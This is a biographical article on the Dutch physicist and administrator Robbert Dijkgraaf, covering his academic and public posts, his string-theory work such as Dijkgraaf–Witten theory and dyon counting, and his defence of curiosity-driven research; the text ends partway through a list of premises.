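# Robbert Dijkgraaf: string theorist, institute director and Dutch minister

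## Education, professorship and presidency of the Dutch academy

Robbert Dijkgraaf, born in Ridderkerk near Rotterdam on 24 January 1960, is a Dutch mathematical physicist who has also led scientific institutions in the Netherlands and the United States. His research is in string theory, the proposal that elementary particles are vibrations of tiny strings, which would unite gravity with quantum physics. Most Dutch people know him from television, from his newspaper columns or as a former minister of education. His posts up to December 2026:

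- 1989–1991: research associate in physics at Princeton University, New Jersey.
- 1991–1992: member, on a temporary appointment, of the Institute for Advanced Study (the Institute), an independent research centre in the town of Princeton, separate from the university, whose scholars choose their own problems.
- 1992–2004: professor of mathematical physics at the University of Amsterdam.
- 2005–2022: university professor in Amsterdam, a personal chair outside the faculties.
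- 2008–2012: president of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW), which advises the Dutch government and runs research institutes.
- 2009–2013: co-chair of the InterAcademy Council, through which national science academies jointly advised the United Nations and other international bodies.
- 2012–2022: director of the Institute.
- January 2022 – July 2024: Minister of Education, Culture and Science for Democrats 66 (D66), the Dutch social-liberal party.
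- Since April 2025: university professor in Amsterdam again, now of Science and Society from an International Perspective.
- Since October 2026: president of the International Science Council (ISC), a non-governmental body formed in 2018 that unites some 250 to 270 academies, scientific unions and other science organisations.

### Physics, painting and physics again

Dijkgraaf grew up without knowing anyone who had been to university. His father worked in the port of Rotterdam and bought books on mathematics and physics that he was proud to own but could not read. Dijkgraaf could later read them, which he calls painful in *Oud-minister Robbert Dijkgraaf*, a November 2026 interview in the Leiden university weekly Mare. He learned only late that organised science existed. At sixteen he came across *Scientific American*, and while still at school he wrote computer programs to calculate the orbit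 of a planet around a black hole, according to van Delft's profile *Robbert Dijkgraaf* (2009).

Dijkgraaf began studying physics at Utrecht University in 1978 but lost interest. Van Delft attributes this to a lack of intellectual challenge, which is consistent with the bachelor's degree cum laude that Dijkgraaf's curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Robbert Dijkgraaf* lists for 1982. He then studied painting for two years at the Gerrit Rietveld Academie, an Amsterdam art school. In 1984 he returned to Utrecht, where he earned a master's degree in theoretical physics in 1986 and a doctorate in 1989, both also cum laude.

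Dijkgraaf's supervisor was Gerard 't Hooft, who later shared the 1999 Nobel Prize in Physics for showing that the quantum theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces gives finite, calculable answers. The twins Erik and Herman Verlinde were fellow students. Only one of the three was supposed to work on string theory, but they all wrote their theses on it.

Dijkgraaf's thesis, *A Geometrical Approach to Two-Dimensional Conformal Field Theory*, concerns the mathematics underlying string theory. A string sweeps out a surface as it moves, much as a moving point traces a line, and the quantum theory of the string is a theory of fields on that surface. Stretching the surface locally must not change the physics as long as angles stay the same. Physicists call a field theory with this property conformal. In three or more dimensions, only shifts, rotations, rescalings, inversions and their combinations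 preserve angles. In two dimensions, infinitely many transformations do. If the points of a plane are labelled by complex numbers z, every map z → f(z) preserves angles wherever f has a non-zero complex derivative. Each transformation constrains the theory, and with so many constraints physicists can solve many of these theories exactly, which they can rarely do for theories of ordinary particles.

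The geometry enters when one puts such a theory on a closed surface, like a sphere, a doughnut or a surface with several holes. String theorists need all of these surfaces because strings split and rejoin, and each extra hole represents one more splitting and rejoining. On each surface they compute the partition function, the number a quantum theory assigns to a space by summing over all configurations of its fields. On a doughnut, it depends on a complex number τ that fixes the doughnut's shape. But τ and −1/τ describe the same doughnut with its two circles swapped, so the partition function Z has to satisfy Z(τ) = Z(−1/τ). A proposed theory that fails this test is inconsistent, even if it is consistent on the flat plane.

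### Princeton and the Amsterdam chairs

Dijkgraaf then spent three years in the United States, two at Princeton University and one at the Institute, where he worked with Edward Witten, the most influential string theorist of the period. In 1992 Amsterdam offered him a professorship. Van Delft reports that colleagues at the Institute advised against it because Amsterdam had little to offer in string theory and professors there had to keep writing grant proposals, whereas Princeton pampered its fellows. Dijkgraaf went anyway, partly out of attachment to the Netherlands and partly from a sense of responsibility.

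In an openly admiring profile, van Delft judged that by 2009 the Amsterdam string group matched the best in the world. Academia Europaea's conference list is more neutral evidence that the group had at least become a meeting place. It includes Strings '97, the field's annual conference, which Dijkgraaf helped bring to Amsterdam in June 1997, and the summer workshops he organised there from 1998 on.

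Accounts differ by a year on when he became university professor, probably because the ordinary chair ended in 2004. The University of Amsterdam and the Institute for Advanced Study's 2011 appointment notice both give 2005. The university's executive board appoints university professors, generally for five years, and expects them to start work that crosses disciplines. According to Van Delft, they receive extra research money and, in many cases, are freed from administration and teaching. Dijkgraaf used much of that freedom to talk to people outside the university.

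### The Spinoza Prize and Proefjes.nl

The money for this came from the Spinoza Prize, the highest scientific award in the Netherlands. The Netherlands Organisation for Scientific Research (NWO), the main Dutch research funder, gives it to a few scientists each year, who are nominated by university rectors and other senior figures. The four laureates in 2003 each received 1.5 million euros for research. NWO cited Dijkgraaf's original and profound work in both mathematics and theoretical physics, particularly string theory, according to Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde (2003). Physics Today's *Two Physicists Claim Share of Dutch Science Prize* (2003) also names two results, the Dijkgraaf–Witten invariants and the Witten–Dijkgraaf–Verlinde–Verlinde equations. Dijkgraaf was the first laureate to have studied under another laureate, 't Hooft, who had won the prize in 1995.

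Part of the money went into string theory, and a substantial part went into two websites for children, Proefjes.nl ("little experiments") and kidzlab.nl. Dijkgraaf explained the choice in an interview with the mathematician Ionica Smeets (Smeets 2007, in *Wiskundigen*). He said that scientists always remember a first moment of discovery in childhood, and that Dutch primary schools taught almost no science; in a newspaper chart of teaching hours by subject, the slice for science was too thin to see. Changing the schools looked slow, so he chose what he called a guerrilla tactic of small stimuli. Students thought up most of the material, while he made introductions and found money. Experiments on Proefjes.nl were meant to be ones a child could start at once with things already in the house.

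He also taught lessons. He and a class of seven-year-olds calculated that air presses on a human body with the weight of two elephants. Another class wrote the numbers from 1 to 100 in a square and coloured in the multiplication tables. A child noticed that the table of three followed the moves of a chess bishop and the table of four those of a knight. He said that quiet pupils suddenly had a lot to say.

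Asked whether the websites had worked, Dijkgraaf pointed to good visitor numbers and to a recent doubling of the government budget for science in primary schools, an extra 30 million euros. Neither figure measures what children learned, and he did not claim credit for the budget increase. His reputation for science communication lasted, and in 2019 he received the first Iris Medal, a Dutch prize in that field. In Avond van Wetenschap & Maatschappij's *Juryrapport Irispenning 2019* (2019), the jury recalled with some glee that he had used Spinoza money to get children to mix cola and milk.

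For adults, Dijkgraaf wrote newspaper pieces, appeared regularly on the television quiz and science programme *Hoe?Zo!*, and campaigned for a science canon. An official canon of Dutch history had left out the physicist Christiaan Huygens, although it printed a picture of a clock he invented. Dijkgraaf wanted a list of fifty scientific subjects that everyone should know, and chaired the committee that drew one up. He told Smeets that scientists have no moral duty to join public debates and, being "only the herbs in the soup", should not claim too much room in them.

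### President of the KNAW

On 19 May 2008 Dijkgraaf became president of the KNAW, at 48 the youngest in its history. The academy, founded in 1808, is a learned society whose members elect new members for their scientific work. It also advises the government by law and owns some eighteen research institutes. In his first speech as president, Dijkgraaf argued that Dutch science owed its strong position to past investment, and that current investment was among the lowest in Europe and still falling.

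*Voor de Wetenschap* (2010), KNAW's strategy for 2010–2015, sets out what Dijkgraaf wanted the academy to do. In the preface, he wrote that scientists could no longer take their authority for granted and had to earn it in open and critical dialogue with citizens. The academy would therefore give more advice on public questions as well as on science policy, with recent debates on arithmetic teaching and climate as models. It would try to get ministries to commission more of this advice, while putting its independence above everything else. It also planned a national list of urgent research questions for 2011 and committed itself to a demonstrable rise in schoolchildren's interest in research by 2015.

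In June 2012 the academy published a paper on Dutch knowledge of climate and sustainability. Dijkgraaf argued in it that science had "a strong role to play", according to ScienceGuide's *Polderkennis voor klimaat* (2012). The academy urged the Netherlands to take a larger part in integrated assessments, reports that combine several disciplines for policymakers. Dijkgraaf already had first-hand experience of how such reports can go wrong.

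### The review of the UN climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body that periodically assesses what scientists know about the climate. Its fourth assessment, published in 2007, contained errors, including a claim that the Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the panel was slow to respond when critics found them. On 10 March 2010, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon and the panel's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. Dijkgraaf co-chaired the council with Lu Yongxiang, president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

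In *Remarks to the United Nations*, Dijkgraaf (2010) accepted the task the same day, subject to his board's approval, and listed the questions to be examined. They were how the panel controls the quality of its data, when authors may use literature that has not been peer reviewed, how experts and governments review drafts, how the full range of scientific views is heard, and how the panel corrects errors after publication. The brief also covered management and communication, but not whether the panel was right about the climate.

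The board appointed twelve experts under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University. They met three times, took evidence in public, and put a questionnaire online that anyone could answer. Their report, InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), was ready by 30 August. The committee found the assessment process successful overall and the management inadequate to it. According to the summary that the InterAcademy Council released, its main recommendations were these:

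- An executive committee, with some members from outside climate science, should act for the panel between its plenary meetings, and a senior executive director should run the secretariat.
- The chair and other leaders should serve for one assessment only. The limit at the time was two six-year terms.
- Leaders, authors and editors should fall under a strict conflict-of-interest policy.
- Review editors should use their authority to make authors deal with every comment, and authors should flag sources without peer review.
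- All working groups should describe uncertainty in the same way, by the amount of evidence and the agreement among experts, and should attach probabilities only where there is enough evidence. One group had assigned "high confidence" to statements with little behind them.

Dijkgraaf and Lu accepted the task, appointed the two monitors who checked that the authors had dealt with the referees' comments, and signed the foreword, but Shapiro's committee wrote the findings. One could question the review's independence, since the council worked under a $950,000 contract with the UN Environment Programme, one of the panel's two parent organisations. Dijkgraaf had promised in March that no UN body would have any control over the study. The report's content is better evidence of independence than that promise, because a committee anxious to please would hardly have told the panel that its chair's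 permitted term was too long. When the first part of the next assessment appeared in 2013, the council's co-chairs were still asking the panel to consider all 22 recommendations.

### Budgets, a fraud and a farewell

The Dutch cabinet that took office in 2010 wanted research to support "top sectors", industries such as chemicals, water and high-tech systems in which the Netherlands could excel. According to a slide presentation by NWO (2011), the cabinet expected NWO and the KNAW to direct 90 million euros to these sectors in 2012 and 350 million in 2015. NWO's target for 2015 was 275 million, more than a third of its 2011 budget. The KNAW's Young Academy, its branch for early-career researchers, called the cuts to fundamental research short-sighted. The cabinet kept its policy but replied, in the papers of the Tweede Kamer (2011), the lower house of parliament, that scientific quality would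 still decide which proposals won and that there would always be room for curiosity-driven research.

In September 2011, news broke that Diederik Stapel, a celebrated Dutch social psychologist, had invented data for many studies. Dijkgraaf said on television that evening that such fraud damages the reputation of science, but that deceit in science is fortunately very rare. *Over de rol van ijdelheid in de wetenschap* (2019), an essay in Rozenberg Quarterly, calls him both right and wrong about that. His reassurance was premature, because nobody had yet looked into how Stapel had got away with it for years.

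The academy then took a more useful step by setting up a committee under the sociologist Kees Schuyt to find out how different disciplines collect, store and share data, and how universities enforce their own rules. Dijkgraaf meanwhile called for a more open research culture, and in November the state secretary for education, Halbe Zijlstra, agreed with him in reply to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Jasper van Dijk (SP) en Jadnanansing (PvdA)* (2011). Schuyt's advice, KNAW's *Zorgvuldig en integer omgaan met wetenschappelijke onderzoeksgegevens* (2012), came out in September 2012, after Dijkgraaf had left. Among other things, it recommended teaching the careful handling of data in both bachelor's and master's programmes. The University of Groningen (2012) reported that the three committees that investigated Stapel credited the KNAW with contributing to the debate on preventing fraud.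 That is about as much as an academy can do here, since the universities employ the researchers and have to enforce the rules.

The academy held Dijkgraaf's farewell on 5 June 2012, shortly after his live prime-time television lecture on the big bang had drawn more than a million viewers. At the ceremony Prime Minister Mark Rutte announced Dijkgraaf's knighthood in the Order of the Netherlands Lion and, according to Maastricht University's *Dijkgraaf, Clevers and Rutte*, attributed the high rankings of Dutch universities to competition for funds and cooperation with industry. Dijkgraaf and his successor, the biologist Hans Clevers, found the rankings remarkable, given that public money for fundamental research kept shrinking. In his address Dijkgraaf defended "useless" research and, as Nieuw Archief voor Wiskunde's *Nieuws* (2012) relates, cited the strong economies of Sweden, Denmark and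 Germany as proof that fundamental research brings prosperity. This is weak proof, because rich countries can also afford more research. He continued to argue for fundamental research during his next ten years at the Institute.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, elected Dijkgraaf a foreign member in 2025. On 30 November 2026 King Willem-Alexander presented him with the Medal of Honour for Art and Science for a scientific career that the government information service called long and meaningful (quoted in Nieuws.nl, *Koning reikt eremedaille uit aan wetenschapper Robbert Dijkgraaf*, 2026).

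## Research in string theory and topological field theory

In much of his research, Dijkgraaf looks for quantum theories simple enough to solve exactly. A quantum system does not follow a single history. Physicists assign each possible history a complex number (of length 1 in the simplest cases), add up the numbers, and use the sum to calculate how likely an outcome is. The partition function is a sum of this kind. There are usually infinitely many possibilities, and physicists have to approximate the sum.

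String theory includes gravity because one vibration of the string has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. The theory also requires extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to notice, and supersymmetry, which pairs each matter-like particle (a fermion) with a force-like one (a boson). The strings would be far too small for any existing accelerator to detect, so string theorists mostly test their ideas by calculating the same quantity in two ways and checking that the answers agree.

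A topological field theory is much simpler. Its results depend only on the overall shape of a space, not on distances within it, so they change if a doughnut is cut open but not if it is stretched. Dijkgraaf's best-known theory of this kind reduces the partition function to a sum simple enough to do by hand.

### Dijkgraaf–Witten theory

A gauge field determines how a quantity changes when it is carried around a loop. In electromagnetism, the quantity rotates by an angle that depends on the magnetic flux through the loop. In *Topological Gauge Theories and Group Cohomology*, Dijkgraaf and Witten (1990) studied gauge fields, including those whose changes come from a finite group. A finite group is a finite set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle.

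With a finite group, nudging a loop cannot alter its group element, because there are no small steps from one element to the next. Only loops that cannot shrink to a point matter. Mathematicians collect the loops of a space M, up to deformation, in its fundamental group. A field configuration is then a homomorphism from the fundamental group to G: it gives every loop an element of G, and running through two loops in succession gives the product of their elements. For a closed, connected three-dimensional space M, the partition function of the basic theory is

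Z(M) = (number of homomorphisms from the fundamental group of M to G) / |G|,

where |G| is the number of elements in G. The division compensates for configurations that differ only in how one describes them.

A 3-torus is like a room where anyone who leaves through a wall, the floor or the ceiling comes back in through the opposite side. It has three independent loops. If the group has two elements, +1 and −1, each loop can carry either one, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations and Z = 8/2 = 4. Real projective space is a solid ball with every point on its surface glued to the opposite point. It has one independent loop that cannot shrink to a point, but going round it twice gives a loop that can. The element on this loop must therefore square to +1. Both +1 and −1 do, so Z = (1 + 1)/2 = 1.

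The theory also has twisted versions, in which configurations count with different phases. To compute a phase, one cuts the space into tetrahedra and labels their edges with group elements. Three of these elements, g, h and k, fix the labels of a whole tetrahedron, which contributes a complex number α(g, h, k) of length 1 (or its inverse, depending on orientation). The phase of the configuration is the product over all tetrahedra. It must not depend on how one cuts up the space, which requires

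α(g, h, k) α(g, hk, l) α(h, k, l) = α(gh, k, l) α(g, h, kl).

Two solutions count as the same twist if they differ only by factors that cancel between neighbouring tetrahedra. The two-element group has exactly one non-trivial twist. On real projective space, this twist gives a phase of −1 to the configuration with −1 on the loop, so Z = (1 − 1)/2 = 0. On the 3-torus Z remains 4, so Z distinguishes the twisted theory from the untwisted one on projective space but not on the torus.

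Dijkgraaf and Witten wrote that these theories have "some claims to being the most simple quantum field theories". Every sum in the theories is finite, so results about them are ordinary mathematics and need no assumption about nature. The Witten–Dijkgraaf–Verlinde–Verlinde equations, from the same period, are the condition for the third derivatives of a single function to serve as the multiplication table of a two-dimensional topological field theory.

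### From invariants to phases of matter

The 4 for the 3-torus is also the number of independent quantum states that a system described by the two-element theory has on the surface of a doughnut. A 3-torus is that surface multiplied by a circle, and the partition function for any surface multiplied by a circle equals the number of independent quantum states on the surface.

Some two-dimensional systems behave like this close to absolute zero. They have several states of lowest energy, whose number depends on the surface but not on its size. Physicists call this topological order. The standard example is the toric code, a grid of quantum bits that Alexei Kitaev proposed in 1997. It realises the two-element gauge theory and has the four states on a torus. No local measurement can tell the four apart, so local noise cannot easily corrupt information stored in them. Moore (2025) explains in *Topological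 BF Theory construction of twisted dihedral quantum double phases* that a finite group and a Dijkgraaf–Witten twist determine all the physical data for a large family of topological orders.

Groups in which the order of operations matters give richer phases. The three loops of a 3-torus commute, so the calculation counts the triples of group elements that commute with each other, then divides by the number of elements in the group. The symmetries of a square have 176 such triples and 8 elements, which gives 22. The symmetries of a triangle have 48 triples and 6 elements, which gives 8.

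Both numbers have since appeared in experiments on a trapped-ion processor made by Quantinuum. *Non-Abelian Topological Order and Anyons on a Trapped-Ion Processor* (2023) reports the phase for the square, which has 22 ground states. In *Universal Gates from Braiding and Fusing Anyons on Quantum Hardware* (2026), Lo, Lyons and colleagues prepared the phase for the triangle, which has 8. They used 54 quantum bits, three for each of 18 sites on a small torus, and reported a fidelity per site between 0.970 and 0.988.

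Lo and colleagues also used the phase for computation. Disturbances in such a phase behave like particles, called anyons, and moving one around another changes the information they jointly hold. The researchers stored three-level units of information in pairs of anyons and entangled two units by moving an anyon from one pair around the other. A correlation that should have risen from 1/3 to 1 rose to 0.86. In principle, this operation and two kinds of measurement are enough for any quantum computation, whereas moving anyons alone would not be enough for this mathematical group.

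The twist may also be useful in quantum computing. According to a calculation in *Magic and Non-Clifford Gates in Topological Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a twisted theory with a four-element group produces the T gate, which quantum computers need but which is hard to implement in many error-correction schemes. The experiments with ions show that people can build the states Dijkgraaf–Witten theory describes, but because the researchers assembled them gate by gate, the experiments do not show that such states occur in a natural material.

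### Counting dyons

In the 1970s Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found that a black hole has an entropy proportional to the area of its horizon. Elsewhere in physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. A black hole with entropy S should then have about e^S internal states. Einstein's theory of gravity gives the area but not the states, so a quantum theory of gravity ought to supply them. Early in 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa used string theory to count the states of certain black holes in five dimensions (four of space and one of time).

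Later that year, Dijkgraaf, Verlinde and Verlinde proposed a formula for four dimensions in *Counting Dyons in N=4 String Theory*. They used a string theory with four times the minimum amount of supersymmetry and 28 kinds each of electric and magnetic charge. A dyon is an object that carries both. Its charges form two lists of 28 numbers, Qe and Qm, but the count depends only on the products Qe², Qm² and Qe·Qm.

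The comparison with black holes is difficult because strings are easy to count when forces are weak, but a black hole forms when gravity is strong. Dijkgraaf and his co-authors therefore considered only dyons that preserve a quarter of the supersymmetry, and counted bosonic families of states minus fermionic ones. As the forces grow stronger, states normally leave this class in pairs of one boson and one fermion, so the difference does not change.

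Purely electric states show how the counting works. They correspond to a string that can vibrate in 24 independent ways. With one unit of vibration there are 24 states. With two units there are 324: 24 in which a single vibration has both units, and 300 in which two vibrations have one each. These numbers are the coefficients in

1/[(1 − x)(1 − x²)(1 − x³)…]²⁴ = 1 + 24x + 324x² + 3200x³ + …

For dyons, Dijkgraaf and colleagues replaced this series by one in three variables, 1/Φ, where Φ is a highly symmetric function that mathematicians already knew. The coefficient for given values of Qe², Qm² and Qe·Qm is the number of dyons, again bosonic minus fermionic. For large charges it grows like e^S, with

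S = π√(Qe²Qm² − (Qe·Qm)²).

This equals the entropy calculated from the horizon area of a black hole with the same charges. Doubling every charge quadruples the entropy. If Qe² and Qm² are both 10 and Qe·Qm is 0, the formula gives S = 10π ≈ 31, or about 4 × 10¹³ states, although it is accurate only for much larger charges.

The agreement is impressive because the area is calculated without using strings, and the dyons are counted without reference to a horizon. The formula also passed other checks. It does not change under the symmetry that exchanges electricity and magnetism, and in a suitable limit it splits into an electric and a magnetic count of the simple kind above. The properties of Φ are established mathematics, but the claim that its coefficients count dyons was less secure in 1996, because the derivation assumed that a five-dimensional membrane wrapped around the hidden dimensions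 itself behaves like a space in which strings move freely. *Recounting Dyons in N=4 String Theory* later derived the same formula from the five-dimensional black holes, apart from a sign that depends on the charges.

The calculation shows that string theory can account for black hole entropy in a case where its equations are tractable, which any candidate quantum theory of gravity should be able to do. It does not test string theory against nature, because the black holes it describes have as much charge as their mass allows, while those that astronomers observe have hardly any, and our world does not have this much supersymmetry.

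### The Dijkgraaf–Vafa correspondence

Gauge theories also describe the forces between elementary particles. The gauge theory of the strong nuclear force, which binds quarks into protons, has three kinds of charge, called "colours". Physicists usually calculate in such theories by perturbation theory, starting from particles that do not interact and adding corrections, each represented by Feynman diagrams. At low energies the strong nuclear force is too powerful for this method to work, and some effects do not appear at any order of the expansion.

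Dijkgraaf and Vafa (2002), in *A Perturbative Window into Non-Perturbative Physics*, found a way round this for many supersymmetric gauge theories. One such theory has N colours and a field Φ whose value at each point is an N × N matrix, with potential V(Φ). The aim is to calculate the effective superpotential W(S), an energy function whose stationary points are the possible vacua, the states of empty space. The variable S measures how strongly gluinos, the supersymmetric partners of the force-carrying gluons, pair up in the vacuum.

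Dijkgraaf and Vafa's recipe discards space and time altogether. One replaces the field by a single matrix of size M × M and computes the integral

Z = ∫ dΦ exp(−Tr V(Φ)/g),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Then one lets M grow and g shrink while keeping S = gM fixed. The logarithm of Z approaches F(S)/g² for some function F, and the effective superpotential is W(S) = −N F′(S), once a scale Λ has absorbed the strength of the gauge force. (Dijkgraaf and Vafa use the opposite overall sign, which does not affect the vacua.) The number of colours N can be as small as 2 even though M goes to infinity.

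For the quadratic potential V = ½mΦ², the integral is a product of bell curves. One divides it by the volume of the group of rotations that merely redescribe the matrix, and for large M finds

F(S) = ½S² log(S/Λ³) − ¾S².

Its derivative is S log(S/Λ³) − S, and multiplying by −N gives

W(S) = N S (1 − log(S/Λ³)).

A vacuum requires W′(S) = −N log(S/Λ³) = 0. The obvious solution is S = Λ³, but S is a complex number, and a complex logarithm is defined only up to multiples of 2πi. Since N log(S/Λ³) is a logarithm of S^N/Λ^(3N), the condition is really S^N = Λ^(3N). It has N solutions,

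S = Λ³ e^(2πik/N), with k = 0, 1, …, N − 1,

evenly spaced around a circle. For three colours they form the corners of a triangle.

Physicists had known this superpotential and its N vacua since the 1980s, but the new method also works for more complicated potentials. For example, adding ⅓λΦ³ to V adds ⅔λ²S³/m³ to F at the first step, from just two diagrams. Only planar diagrams contribute, meaning those that can be drawn on a sheet of paper without lines crossing. 't Hooft had shown in the 1970s that planar diagrams dominate when the number of colours is very large, but here they give the exact answer for any number of colours.

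Dijkgraaf and Vafa had proved their result for gauge theories that arise within string theory and sketched a proof for others. Two papers soon removed the need for string theory. In *Perturbative Computation of Glueball Superpotentials*, Dijkgraaf, Grisaru and colleagues worked directly with Feynman diagrams. A diagram with L loops contributes 2L gluino factors, and each glueball field S contains two of them. In the notation that tracks colours, each closed colour line can hold at most one S, so the diagram needs at least L such lines. Only planar diagrams contribute, because they have L + 1 lines and all others have fewer than L. The integrals over the momenta of bosons and fermions then cancel, leaving a matrix integral that doesn't depend on space and time.

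Cachazo, Douglas and colleagues took a different approach in *Chiral Rings and Anomalies in Supersymmetric Gauge Theory* (2002). They used anomalies, which occur when quantum effects break a symmetry of the classical theory, here in a calculable way. The resulting equations for the gauge theory were identical to those for the matrix integral, so the solutions had to agree.

Cachazo and colleagues also made clear that their argument gives the corrections due to Φ but does not prove that the gluons confine, or that one may treat S as an elementary field and look for the stationary points of W. Physicists believe both for good reasons, and the count of N vacua above relies on them. The theories are related to the one that describes real quarks but differ from it, so physicists cannot use the method to calculate the mass of a proton.

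### Contemplating the end of physics

Supersymmetry could in principle have been detected at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. But the collider has found no supersymmetric partners or other new elementary particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, as The Quanta Podcast's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* (2026) recounts. Dijkgraaf, then director of the Institute, responded to the resulting pessimism in his Quanta Magazine essay *Contemplating the End of Physics* (2020).

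Dijkgraaf began with the recent discovery of the Higgs boson, detection of gravitational waves and first image of a black hole, but conceded that one could trace all these successes to old ideas. He also pointed to dark matter and dark energy, which make up 95 percent of the universe and which nobody understands. But he spent most of the essay arguing that it is short-sighted to measure progress by new particles and forces. Knowing the rules of chess does not make anyone a grandmaster. New laws can emerge from the collective behaviour of many known parts, as when the vibrations of atoms in a solid behave like particles of sound. Physicists could even work backwards, designing a law and then building a system that obeys it. He saw science moving from the study of "what is" to "what could be".

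The mathematician Peter Woit of Columbia University, a long-standing critic of string theory, replied the same day in a blog post also titled *Contemplating the End of Physics* (Woit, 2020). He read the essay as a surrender. In 1996 the journalist John Horgan had predicted that the search for new fundamental laws would stall, and leading string theorists, including Witten, had protested. To Woit, the director of the Institute now seemed to agree with Horgan and to recommend that physicists study materials instead. Woit thought Dijkgraaf was passing over the failure of decades of theoretical work at Princeton because his job was to raise enthusiasm and money. The essay indeed never mentions string theory.

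"Surrender" is too strong a summary of the essay. The mathematical physicist John Baez pointed out under Woit's post that Dijkgraaf had called dark matter and dark energy new physics, and had written that the work of physics would not be complete while such mysteries remained. Woit answered that Horgan had never denied that open problems would remain, only that physicists would make progress on them. He added that dark energy appears to be a single unexplained number that no one has a viable idea how to calculate. Woit's argument is stronger on this point, because Dijkgraaf shows that there are basic laws left to find but does not say how anyone might find them.

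His other answer is that emergent laws are fundamental too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the same discussion that working out what known laws allow one to build is engineering, however difficult and admirable. Peter Shor, a pioneer of quantum computing, defended such work against another commenter who had dismissed it, arguing that chemists also make new substances to understand chemistry better, and no one denies that this is science. In the abstract of a lecture the following year, *The Future of Fundamental Physics* (Dijkgraaf 2021), Dijkgraaf still held that many more fundamental laws lie hidden in systems that people could make, and he asked for an open mind about what unity and progress in physics mean. The trapped-ion experiments are a good example, because physicists built a system that obeys a theory from 1990, three decades after it was proposed.

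## Directing the Institute for Advanced Study and defending research without an immediate use

The Institute for Advanced Study exists for research like Dijkgraaf and Witten's, which has no foreseeable uses and may never have any. Dijkgraaf became its director on 1 July 2012. In its announcement of his appointment, he called the institute a beacon for curiosity-driven research, meaning research chosen for the question it answers rather than an expected application.

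The Institute has no students and awards no degrees. A small permanent faculty works in four schools (historical studies, mathematics, natural sciences and social science), alongside some 200 visiting members a year. The professors of each school select its visitors and propose new colleagues. The director takes the proposals for professors to the board of trustees, manages the budget and the campus, and raises money, but does not tell anyone what to study. Trying to overrule the faculty can cause a director trouble, as it did in 1973, when the director Carl Kaysen got the trustees to approve the appointment of the sociologist Robert Bellah against the votes of most professors. National newspapers covered the revolt that followed.

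There was no quarrel of that sort during Dijkgraaf's term. The professors who joined under him include the mathematicians Jacob Lurie and Akshay Venkatesh, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, the year he arrived. The sociologist Alondra Nelson and the political theorist Wendy Brown joined in social science. Since the schools choose the candidates, these appointments are better evidence of the Institute's ability to attract people than of Dijkgraaf's taste.

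He had more direct responsibility for money, and here too he started with an advantage, because a $200 million campaign was already under way when he arrived. Two trustees, the mathematician and hedge-fund founder James Simons and the software developer Charles Simonyi, had pledged half the total on condition that other donors matched it, and the Institute passed the target in 2015. Scholars at the Institute do not have to write grant proposals, largely because a few very rich people value their work and fund it. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's annual report for 2017–2018, Simons had by then given nearly $150 million in all.

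### Houses beside a battlefield

Dijkgraaf also inherited a dispute over the Institute's plan to build faculty housing next to Princeton Battlefield State Park. The Institute wanted to put seven detached houses and eight townhouses on its land, where part of the battle had taken place on 3 January 1777, when George Washington's troops defeated a British force. It argued that a community of scholars depends on people living within walking distance of one another, and that local house prices were driving professors away. It also pointed out that it had already given up land to enlarge the park in the 1970s.

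The Princeton Battlefield Society, a local preservation group, objected that Washington's decisive counterattack had crossed this field. The planning board approved the houses in 2012, but the society kept challenging them in court and before state agencies, and national preservation groups supported it.

The parties settled in December 2016. The Institute agreed to sell almost 15 acres for $4 million to the Civil War Trust, a charity that buys battlefields and would add the land to the park. The Institute could build 16 townhouses on the rest of the site. It gave up the detached houses but ended up with one more home than it had planned, so it could probably have offered a similar layout years earlier.

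### A programme in machine learning

In autumn 2017 the Institute began a three-year programme in theoretical machine learning, led by Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton University. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google and a trustee of the Institute, and the philanthropist Wendy Schmidt funded it with $2 million (Institute for Advanced Study, *$2 Million Donation from Eric and Wendy Schmidt Supports Launch of Program*). In the final year 18 members, some of them recent PhDs, took part each term, studying how modern data was changing optimisation and statistics (Institute for Advanced Study, *Special Year on Optimization, Statistics, and Theoretical Machine Learning*).

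The programme studied algorithms that companies had built to recognise images and play games. Nobody could explain why they worked so well, and in *Establishing a theoretical understanding of machine learning*, Avi Wigderson, the Institute's senior computer scientist, gives this as the reason for studying them. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave one of the programme's public lectures in 2017–18. Dijkgraaf later took up one of LeCun's arguments in print.

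Dijkgraaf left early to take a cabinet post in The Hague. The Institute had already named the medieval historian David Nirenberg as his successor, for a five-year term, renewable for another five (Town Topics, 2021). After Dijkgraaf accepted the post, the Institute brought the handover forward from 1 July to 1 February 2022, according to Social Science Space's *Institute for Advanced Study Draws from Humanities for New Director* (2022).

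### The usefulness of useless knowledge

As director, Dijkgraaf adopted the case for research without an immediate use made by the Institute's first director, Abraham Flexner, an educator who had earlier reformed American medical schools. In "The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge", published in *Harper's Magazine* in October 1939, Flexner recalled asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who had been the most useful worker in science. Eastman named the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi. Flexner replied that someone was bound to invent radio once James Clerk Maxwell had worked out the theory of electromagnetic waves and Heinrich Hertz had detected them, and that neither man had been thinking of a use.

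Princeton University Press republished the essay in 2017 with a companion essay by Dijkgraaf, "The World of Tomorrow". The title was the theme of the 1939 New York World's Fair, and Dijkgraaf also uses the fair in the slides of a later talk, *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*. Einstein spoke at the opening and visitors could see television, but the fair had nothing on nuclear physics or computers, which both changed the world within a decade.

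Flexner's and Dijkgraaf's argument can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter most in practice.
2. Many of the most valuable technologies rest on discoveries by people who were not looking for them.
3. Funders who demand a likely use will turn such people away.
4. The rare successes are worth enough to pay for the many failures.
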